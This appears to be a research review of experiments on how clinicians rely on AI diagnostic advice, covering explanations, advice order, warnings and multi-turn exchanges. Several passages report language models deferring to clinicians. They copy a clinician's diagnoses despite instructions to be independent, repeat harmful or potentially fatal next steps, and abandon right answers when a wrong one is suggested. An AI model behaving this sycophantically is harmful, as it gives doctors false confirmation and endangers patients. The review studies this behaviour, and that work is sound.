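Clinicians sometimes learn what happened to their patients, which might teach them when to distrust an AI system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

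The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, it raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, or 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

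| Measure | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug is useless (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues asked only the 105 physicians in the first experiment how reliable the labels had been. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who rated the system as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely.

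Learning from outcomes is a different task from finding an error in a single case. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can check it against the mammogram. In these experiments, a physician could not tell from a single patient that a label was wrong, because some highly sensitive patients would fail to recover even if the labels were accurate. The physician had to remember many outcomes, separate treated from untreated patients within each group, and compare their recovery rates.

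The physicians' own decisions also distorted the evidence. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. About 65% of the first group and 48% of the second recovered, only because more of the first group received an effective drug. A physician who compared only the overall recovery rates would have found that the labels seemed to work. She also had only about three untreated "high sensitivity" patients from whom to judge what happened without the drug.

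That trap was absent from the second experiment, where 70% of patients in both groups recovered whatever the physician did, but the labels still influenced the ratings. The physicians may have been rating how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. This would explain the ratings of 69.5 and 67.6, which are close to 70, but not the lower ratings in the other group, whose treated patients also recovered 70% of the time.

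Vinas and colleagues consider whether the physicians were right to defer to the system. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them the system was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their first decisions, but a less convincing one of the ratings they gave after 60 patients, when they had evidence of their own. However, the task was artificial, and the participants came from an online platform where they described themselves as doctors.

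A hospital can make this comparison far more easily from its records than a doctor can from memory. But if staff follow the system's advice closely, the records will contain few patients for whom they went against it.

### Planted errors and real errors

Planted errors are far more common than most real ones. They made up 30% of the last 40 BI-RADS suggestions and half of the LLM's recommendations to the group that received flawed advice. Participants who notice several errors may become more careful than they would be in a clinic. They may also suspect that they are being tested, particularly if they know the study is about AI. Both effects would make overreliance look smaller than it is in practice.

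The lack of a real patient may have the opposite effect. A radiologist who knows her answer can't cause a missed cancer has less reason to put effort into checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Because these influences work in different directions, the experimental figures can't be adjusted to give a rate for patient care.

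Researchers also have to decide what a wrong output looks like. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, reversed the correct recommendation in a quarter of cases and kept the errors plausible enough to need checking. Real systems may fail on images that people also find difficult, which would make the errors harder to catch, or on images that any radiologist would find easy.

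Clinicians also accept wrong automated readings outside experiments, when the patients are real. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of records from before the current systems, in which a computer had wrongly read electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. The acceptance rate is much lower than the mammogram figures might suggest.

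### What happens when errors are rare

The accuracy formula from the start of the report gives a rough idea of how the BI-RADS results would change with a better system. For inexperienced radiologists, the calculation is:

- 30% of suggestions wrong: 0.70 × 79.7% + 0.30 × 19.8% = 61.7%
- 5% of suggestions wrong: 0.95 × 79.7% + 0.05 × 19.8% = 76.7%

| Radiologists | Accuracy with 30% wrong | Accuracy with 5% wrong |
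|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 71.3% | 80.5% |

The calculation assumes that radiologists would respond to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment, even if the AI were wrong less often. It also assumes that the rarer errors would fall on equally difficult mammograms.

The first assumption is doubtful, but it hardly matters for inexperienced readers. Out of 1,000 mammograms, they would misread about 241 with wrong suggestions if the system had a 30% error rate, and about 40 if it had a 5% rate. Even if they trusted the more accurate system so much that they misread every mammogram with a wrong suggestion, that number would rise only to 50. With that system, they would also misread about 193 mammograms despite correct suggestions, so they would gain more from following correct suggestions than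 from resisting wrong ones.

A more accurate system can do more harm when clinicians were already good at catching errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and a careful doctor catches 90 of the errors, so 10 get through. If a new system is wrong in 50 cases, but the doctor relaxes and catches half of the errors, 25 get through. When the error rate halves, more errors still get through if the share the doctor misses more than doubles.

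A doctor who has checked 100 outputs and found one mistake will probably put less effort into checking the next. Reminding people about errors may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 university students played the part of clinicians. Some were told that the AI system was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some nothing about its accuracy. Warning people about errors made them less likely to adopt the system's bias. To find out how vigilance changes with accuracy itself, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to systems with different error rates and give them time to get used to each system.

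Errors can also be common in one group of patients even when the average error rate is low. A system that is wrong for 5% of patients overall might be wrong for 30% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and for about 2% of everyone else. On the BI-RADS figures, inexperienced radiologists would then be right for 61.7% of that group, but still for 76.7% of the hospital's patients overall.

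## Experiments on explanations written by language models

An LLM can write out an argument for a diagnosis in ordinary prose, whereas a clinician looking at a heat map or a SHAP chart has to work out the argument. Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether such prose improves doctors' decisions, and their results seem to conflict. Radiologists did best when an LLM set out its reasoning step by step, while primary care physicians did best when they saw only a prediction.

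In the radiology experiment, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed a diagnosis for each case. A control group worked without help, and three other groups saw output from GPT-4 in one of these formats:

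- a short answer of about 60 words, with one diagnosis and little or no reasoning
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a brief comment on each
- a chain-of-thought explanation, which led step by step to one diagnosis

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. She had melanoma of the eye. The chain-of-thought explanation connected the years of blindness with a slow-growing eye tumour and concluded that a melanoma had spread. The short answer also mentioned melanoma as a possibility. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and left melanoma out.

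The other experiment is the skin study mentioned earlier, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports that 153 primary care physicians each viewed 12 photographs and were asked for up to three diagnoses per photograph. An image model supplied a prediction and a confidence score. Some physicians saw only these, while others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

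| | Spitzer and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 101 radiologists | 153 primary care physicians |
| Information about the patient | Description and scan | Skin photograph |
| Source of the diagnosis | GPT-4 | A separate image model |
| Source of the explanation | GPT-4, in the same answer | GPT-4V, afterwards |
| AI diagnosis right | 75% (short answer), 80% (chain of thought) | About 79% |
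| Change in doctors' accuracy with the written explanation, compared with the plainest output (95% confidence interval) | +7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) | −8.1 points (−20.7 to 4.4) |

The loss in the skin study was not statistically significant. The two confidence intervals overlap only between 0.3 and 4.4 points, so chance could explain the disagreement, but the chance error would have to be fairly large. The designs also differ, because Xu and colleagues kept the prediction the same and changed only what accompanied it, while in the radiology experiment the diagnosis could change along with the format.

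### Whether the reasoning exposed errors

Radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher than in the control group with the short answer and 2.5 points higher with the list of diagnoses, but either gain could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong. Their figures for adherence, which for the list means agreement with its first diagnosis, can be used to test this.

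| GPT-4's output | Short answer | List | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses with chain of thought and 30.6% with the short answer. If the reasoning had exposed errors, the rate would have been lower with chain of thought, so that account fits the comparison with the list but not the comparison with the short answer. The evidence is limited, since the chain-of-thought diagnosis was wrong in only four cases.

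The second row also fits this account poorly. When a chain of thought contained errors but reached the right diagnosis, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. If they had checked each step carefully, they should have been more hesitant. Some of the errors may have been trivial, and many radiologists probably recognised the right diagnosis without the explanation. Still, the radiologists seem to have been persuaded by the explanations more than they scrutinised them.

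Most of the 7.2-point advantage over the short answer in fact came from cases that GPT-4 got right. The accuracy formula from the start of the report has one term for these cases, which is the share of right outputs multiplied by the share that doctors followed:

- chain of thought: 0.80 × (90.8% to 94.0%) = 72.6 to 75.2 points
- short answer: 0.75 × (81.2% to 90.1%) = 60.9 to 67.6 points

The gap between these ranges is at least 5 points, so better handling of GPT-4's errors can account for at most about 2 more. Part of the 5 points comes from a single case, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with chain of thought and in 15 with the short answer. That difference could easily be chance.

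If asking a model for step-by-step reasoning made its diagnoses more accurate, a hospital would still benefit, but its doctors wouldn't need to read the reasoning for that to happen.

It is less clear why the list did badly. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. However, the list was wrong in more cases than the other formats, and its extra errors may have been more tempting. Some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without help. The result is discouraging for Miller's proposal to show doctors evidence for several diagnoses, but this was not a fair test of the proposal because the list labelled its first entry the best fit.

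### How firm the radiology result is

Spitzer and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for differences between the groups. One version accounted for the radiologists' experience and skills, and another for how long they took and how much text they read and wrote.

| Analysis | Chain of thought compared with no help | Chain of thought compared with short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | +12.2 points (P = 0.001) | +7.2 points (P = 0.040) |
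| Adjusted for experience and skills | +15.1 points (P < 0.001) | +7.0 points (P = 0.081) |
| Adjusted for time and length of text | +4.6 points (P = 0.012) | +2.5 points (no test reported) |

The advantage over no help remained after both adjustments. The advantage over the short answer lost statistical significance in the first adjusted analysis, although its size hardly changed. The fall to 2.5 points is hard to interpret because chain-of-thought explanations were about three times as long as short answers, so adjusting for length may remove some of the effect of the reasoning itself.

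Another analysis adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists' odds of answering correctly were about 1.7 times as high with chain of thought as with the short answer (confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5). This is the best evidence that the text affected accuracy apart from the quality of the diagnosis. It does not show how, because radiologists could have done better either by following correct diagnoses more readily or by catching more errors.

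Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, radiologists were correct 77.6% of the time without help, 89.6% with the short answer, 94.0% with chain of thought and 95.8% with the list. They found no significant benefit from chain of thought in this analysis.

That result doesn't settle the matter either. The percentages correspond to only eight of the 20 cases, too few to detect a modest effect. Nearly everyone who saw GPT-4's output answered correctly, so it was probably right in all eight, which would mean the radiologists had no errors to catch.

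The radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, even though they were more accurate with some than with others. A department that chose a format by asking its staff how helpful each one was would have had no reason to avoid the list.

### Physicians with few right answers to lose

In the skin study, all four displays helped the physicians. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with an LLM explanation, which was the smallest gain of the four.

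Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw, but physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If they would have been right on 11.5% of those cases unaided, all 153 physicians together had about 44 right answers to lose, or roughly 11 for each display. The experiment therefore can't show that clinicians recognised the AI's mistakes, which is how Zewe interprets the result in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study.

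Accuracy also does not change when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, so a physician could have adopted every wrong AI diagnosis this way and still appeared resilient. To measure resistance, researchers would have to count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis, including from a different wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues tried to identify deferential participants, defined as those who answered correctly only when the prediction was correct. On this measure, 320 medical students who did the same task deferred more than the physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a statement from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall that is weaker when the AI's suggestion comes before the doctor's own judgement.

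The definition does not distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 74% chance of missing every case the AI got wrong (0.885^2.5 ≈ 0.74). Students who knew less would be more likely to miss them all. The comparison accounted for participants' expertise in skin disease, but that may not remove the problem.

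The physicians' main problem was that they relied too little on the image model. The model was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only about a third of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%. Many of them probably added the model's prediction to their list without putting it first.

Anything that encouraged these physicians to follow the AI would have raised their accuracy, as with the sonographers who estimated fetal age. Showing the prediction alone may have worked well because it gave the physicians less to dispute.

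With GPT-4V's explanations, the physicians' confidence better reflected whether they were right, a benefit that the accuracy figures don't measure. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With the LLM explanations, the correlation was 0.49. This matters because a doctor who feels unsure when she is wrong can refer the patient or take a biopsy. The improvement held even when the AI's prediction was wrong, whereas the other explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy in those cases.

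GPT-4V's text also differed in kind from GPT-4's reasoning in the radiology experiment. GPT-4V received another model's prediction and wrote a justification for it, so its text was a post-hoc explanation based on very little evidence from that model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

### Readers who cannot check the argument

The 623 lay people had the easier task of deciding whether a mole was a melanoma. They were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. Because they were right without AI far more often than the physicians were, wrong predictions could turn more of their right answers into wrong ones, and this effect was clear.

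| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction with LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanation made lay people follow the AI more closely, whether the AI was right or wrong. They did better overall with the explanation than with the prediction alone because 10 of every 12 predictions were right. On these figures, they would do better with the prediction alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

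When the AI was wrong, the LLM explanations also made lay people's confidence match their accuracy less closely. The explanations rarely described skin features that were absent. More often, they cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see, which lay people could not judge.

In an experiment with 257 medical students, explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points overall (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9).

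In a smaller trial, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer exam questions with no explanation, correct AI explanations or misleading ones. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it. Students who saw misleading explanations were also not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

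EndoAI (2026) reports that each group had 37 students, who had not yet begun their main clinical training, and that each student answered 25 questions. Many of the misleading explanations drew false conclusions from accurate premises. The group without explanations scored 21%, about what guessing would achieve on five-option questions. These students could rarely have checked a conclusion against their own knowledge, so the trial is a poor guide to how doctors would respond. Correct explanations also had plenty of room to improve such low scores, and it is unclear why they did not.

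### Reasoning as persuasion

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that models should not offer chain-of-thought text as an explanation at all. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment. Chain-of-thought text reads like a person thinking aloud, with phrases about weighing evidence and revising assumptions, so readers easily credit the model with understanding. They defer to the model when they also believe it knows better than they do, since people don't defer to everyone who can think.

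Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted established medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't". They also point out that the displayed reasoning may be unfaithful, and that users of current products often see only a summary of it, which a smaller model may have written.

Even if a chain of thought faithfully described how a model reached its answer, the answer could be wrong, and the doctor would still have to notice the error.

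The radiology figures only partly support this argument. If chain of thought were purely persuasive, radiologists should have followed wrong diagnoses more often with it than with the short answer, but they did not. They did, however, often follow chain-of-thought outputs in which the diagnosis was right despite flawed reasoning.

Lack and colleagues want designers to limit the reasoning shown to users in high-stakes settings such as medicine. This would protect doctors from reasoning that only sounds good, but it would also remove statements they can check. A chain of thought includes claims about the patient, such as that she has been blind in one eye for years. Doctors can check these against the record, even if they can never check whether the model reached its answer the way the chain of thought implies.

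### A newer model with citations

Both main experiments used models from the GPT-4 generation. Spitzer and colleagues ran theirs in late 2025 with a version from February 2024. Newer models make different mistakes and often support their answers with links to published sources, which the doctor can also check.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with Llama 4 Scout, a more recent model. The system searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and searches again if it finds too little evidence. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

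The physicians' reliance on the system depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported its answer.

| Source seemed to support the AI's answer | Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the AI was wrong but a source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Across both rows, they gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the AI was wrong. These physicians had many more right answers to lose than those in the skin photograph study, and they seemed much less likely to keep them.

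Relying on a supported answer was still sensible, because the AI was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the first row (84%). Doubting an unsupported answer was harder to justify, because the AI was still right in 50 of those 75 disagreements. When the physicians kept their own answers in these cases, they were right 23 times and missed a correct AI answer 33 times.

The study does not show that the citations caused these differences. The physicians judged the support themselves, and those who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge the sources separately from the answer, but few people can do this perfectly. No group saw the answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the sources.

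The number of wrong answers doctors face depends heavily on the model. Chanda and colleagues also tested the system without physicians on questions from case reports published in 2025 or later. It answered 62.2% correctly with Llama 4 and 80.5% with GPT-5. A hospital that switched from Llama 4 to GPT-5 would roughly halve the wrong answers its doctors had to catch. Doctors might catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors, depending on how convincing those errors are, but the reader study can't show which because it used only Llama 4 Scout.

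## Experiments on the order of advice and on repeated exchange

A hospital can change how doctors use an AI system without changing its explanations, for example by asking them to write down a diagnosis before they see the AI output, warning them when the output is likely to be wrong, or encouraging them to question it. In their skin experiment, Xu and colleagues varied both the kind of explanation and whether participants gave their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI output. Neither made a significant difference to the physicians' final accuracy. Two trials of more elaborate procedures found gains, but neither varied the explanation separately.

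### Seeing the advice first or second

In the human-first order that Xu and colleagues tested, physicians diagnosed each photograph first without the AI output and then with it. In the AI-first order, they saw the output immediately and then reconsidered their diagnosis with the output hidden. Final accuracy differed by only about 2 percentage points between the orders, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

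The order may have had more effect on deference. Among physicians who received LLM explanations, the share who were fully deferential, meaning right only when the AI was, was 19 points higher when the AI came first. But the 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of display and order, about 19 in each, so 19 points is only three or four people. Xu and colleagues also report that seeing the AI output first led to worse results when the output was wrong. They call their findings "clear evidence" for asking doctors first, which is too strong for such small groups. Still, it is plausible that a physician who has just read a fluent argument for one diagnosis finds it harder to think of another.

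A trial of 70 US physicians leans slightly the other way. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

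Physicians scored 85% with AI as the first opinion, 82% with AI as the second opinion and 75% with conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which matter most to a patient, and that difference was statistically significant.

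The 75% is the average of the first answers from the 43 physicians who later received a second opinion, not a result from a separate control group. Their gain of 7 points therefore includes anything they would have gained by looking at the case again.

The two experiments are compatible because deference lowers accuracy only when the advice is wrong. Suppose that seeing the AI output first raises doctors' accuracy by 3 points in cases where the AI is right and lowers it by 12 points where it is wrong:

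- AI right in 80% of cases: 0.80 × 3 − 0.20 × 12 = 0
- AI right in 90% of cases: 0.90 × 3 − 0.10 × 12 = +1.5 points

Doctors can therefore defer more to AI without any change in average accuracy, as Xu and colleagues found, and with a better system the average can rise. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their system scored 87% by itself, so following it more closely usually helped. After the second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

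### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

Asking the physician first creates a different problem if she then shows her answer to the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of the cases where the AI had seen the physician's answers, despite explicit instructions to disregard them, and in 3% of those where the AI had answered first.

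Agreement from an AI system is weak evidence that a doctor is right if the system is more likely to agree after seeing her diagnosis. Suppose her first diagnosis is right 70% of the time. If an independent system agrees with 80% of her right diagnoses and 10% of her wrong ones, its agreement raises the probability that she is right to 95%. If the system has seen her answer and agrees with 95% of her right diagnoses and 60% of her wrong ones, its agreement raises the probability only to 79%, although the confirmation on her screen looks the same.

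*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a clinician's input changes the answers of eight models, in 21 configurations, using 61 published case records. Each model first answered alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and instructions to do its own analysis. When an expert's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because they copied it from the list. When the list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often.

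Models varied widely around these averages. A misleading list lowered GPT-4o's rate by 29.8 points but had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro. The misleading clinicians also proposed harmful next steps, which physicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the most severe steps, those that could lead to death, while GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

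Two safeguards worked well in these simulations. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy lost to misleading lists in the three models Lopez and colleagues tested this way. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% on average. More simply, a doctor can write down her diagnosis but not show it to the system until it has answered. Neither would then anchor the other, and she could still ask for a comparison afterwards.

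### A traffic light beside the advice

A warning can also direct a doctor's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier shown that 20 hours of AI training did not protect physicians from planted errors. In the new trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

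Half the participants in the trial saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a numerical rating of each recommendation, with a traffic light beside it. The rating was the average judgement of three LLMs from different model families. Participants who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

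The physicians received both warnings together, so the trial does not show which one helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because a benchmark figure is the same for every case and doctors cannot use it to decide which recommendation to check.

A traffic light can itself be wrong. The 7.6 points are an average over all six vignettes, so they do not show what happens when it is. The consequences depend on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, and is green otherwise. The table shows what doctors would see in 1,000 recommendations.

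| | Half of the advice wrong, as in the trial | 5% of the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 450 | 135 |
| Red lights on wrong advice | 400 (89%) | 40 (30%) |
| Green lights | 550 | 865 |
| Green lights on wrong advice | 100 (18%) | 10 (1%) |

Nearly nine in ten red lights are justified at the trial's error rate, but with a more accurate system seven in ten are false alarms, and doctors may learn to ignore the red lights. Only ten wrong recommendations get a green light, but they are the hardest to catch because the light gives doctors a reason to stop checking. Breast screening readers similarly spent less time on mammograms that the AI had left unmarked.

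The three rating models may also miss the errors that matter, which are the ones ChatGPT makes unprompted. Such a mistake could come from a gap in the medical literature or a common misconception, and models trained on much the same text could share it. The researchers deliberately inserted the errors in this trial, and another LLM may spot those easily, so a trial of naturally occurring errors would be a harder test.

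### What physicians asked and what they checked

In the first trials, access to a chatbot without any such procedure helped physicians little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy* gives median scores of 76 with GPT-4 and 74 without it for the 50 physicians, and about 92 for GPT-4 alone.

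Their next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, examined how 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and further tests. According to Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher and spent longer on each case than those without it, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it.

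The diagnostic result may have been poor because GPT-4 received the whole case when tested alone, whereas physicians chose how much to enter. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, examined this using chat logs of 253 cases from the two trials and interviews with 22 physicians. Most commonly, physicians pasted in the whole case or typed short queries as they would into a search engine. Others pasted selected parts or wrote a summary.

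None of the four was associated with higher scores. Physicians who pasted in the whole case gave GPT-4 much the same information as it had when working alone, yet they did no better than the others. They must therefore have lost much of GPT-4's advantage after its answer appeared. But the comparison is not randomised, and physicians may have pasted in the cases they found hardest.

Rahdari and colleagues studied that later stage by asking 12 clinicians to think aloud while working through complex cases. When free to use an LLM as they liked, the clinicians mostly looked up facts or sought confirmation. They scanned the reply, picked out one detail that supported what they already thought, and moved on. One physician whom Siden and colleagues interviewed used the chatbot similarly, telling it "I'm thinking this, this is what I'm going to put in" to see whether the data supported the idea.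 Lopez and colleagues' results suggest that presenting an idea this way is likely to get agreement, whether or not the idea is right.

Clinicians can also leave out details when they summarise a case for a chatbot. One physician, who had summarised one case and pasted in the full text of another, noticed that the chatbot picked up details from the full text that the summary had "glossed over". These studies describe physicians' habits but do not count the errors they caught or missed.

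These habits can change. In the second phase of their study, Rahdari and colleagues asked five clinicians to write a note to a specialist and use it as the prompt. These clinicians engaged more critically with the reply. Writing a referral is familiar to doctors and makes them decide what is important about a patient and what they want to know, which may help even before the AI answers. We don't know whether writing the note improved the clinicians' decisions.

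### Displays that give doctors something to check

Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial, and their physicians started from almost the same level. They attribute their larger gain to tailoring the chatbot for collaboration. The design included a side-by-side comparison of the physician's and the AI's analyses in a table, which listed each candidate diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and summarised the evidence for and against it. The table resembles Miller's proposal for evaluative AI and gives a doctor specific statements to compare with the record.

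Their explanation is plausible but untested, because no group in the trial used an ordinary chatbot. Physicians in both groups also had access to the table, so the trial cannot separate the table's effect from the effect of the AI's advice. The system also failed to produce the table in 10% of the second-opinion cases. Physicians in the newer trial had more experience with chatbots. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

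Comparison images also give doctors something to check, particularly in dermatology and radiology. How useful they are depends on which images the system retrieves. Xu and colleagues' system showed images that resembled the patient's and had the same label as the AI's prediction, so if the AI predicted melanoma, every comparison image was a melanoma. When the prediction is wrong, such images can make it look more convincing and give the doctor little evidence against it.

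The results for lay people fit this concern. With comparison images, their accuracy rose by 10.9 points when the AI was right and fell by 17.0 points when it was wrong. Both changes were slightly larger than with the prediction alone, which suggests that the images made people follow the AI more closely whether or not it was right. A fairer display would also show the most similar images with a different diagnosis, so that a doctor could check whether the patient's lesion resembles those just as much.

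### Whether models keep a right answer when challenged

A doctor who doubts an AI output will naturally suggest an alternative and see how the AI responds. If the AI switches whenever she does this, she learns nothing from its response. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on medical questions. The model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. If it chose correctly, the researchers suggested other wrong answers one at a time, without giving it any new facts about the patient, and each time the model could keep its answer or switch.

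Small chances of switching add up, so a model that keeps the right answer 95% of the time at each step will keep it through three wrong suggestions only 86% of the time (0.95³). On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the models ended with the right answer 16.4 percentage points less often, on average, than when they saw all the options together.

Guo and colleagues also removed the right answer from the options, so that the model should have replied "none of the above" and kept to that answer. This was much harder for the models. On clinical cases from the JAMA journals, GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points when it had to keep to a right answer but 29.5 points when it had to keep rejecting wrong ones. After correctly rejecting every option so far, some models accepted right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate.

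That second situation is common because doctors often consult an AI when none of the obvious diagnoses fits. If a doctor then asks "could it be lupus?" and gets a yes, the answer may reflect only the fact that she suggested lupus.

Lopez and colleagues also simulated disagreements over several turns. Some models conformed to almost anything the clinician said, while others were dogmatic. Even otherwise resilient models had trouble with misleading arguments. Resistance alone is a poor goal, because a model that never changes its answer cannot use a doctor's correction. Both studies used scripted challenges, and real doctors may argue better or give up sooner. GPT-5.2's small loss when it started with a right answer suggests that newer models can be much steadier in that situation, but its larger loss shows that the improvement does not extend to every kind of challenge.

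### One case through three rounds

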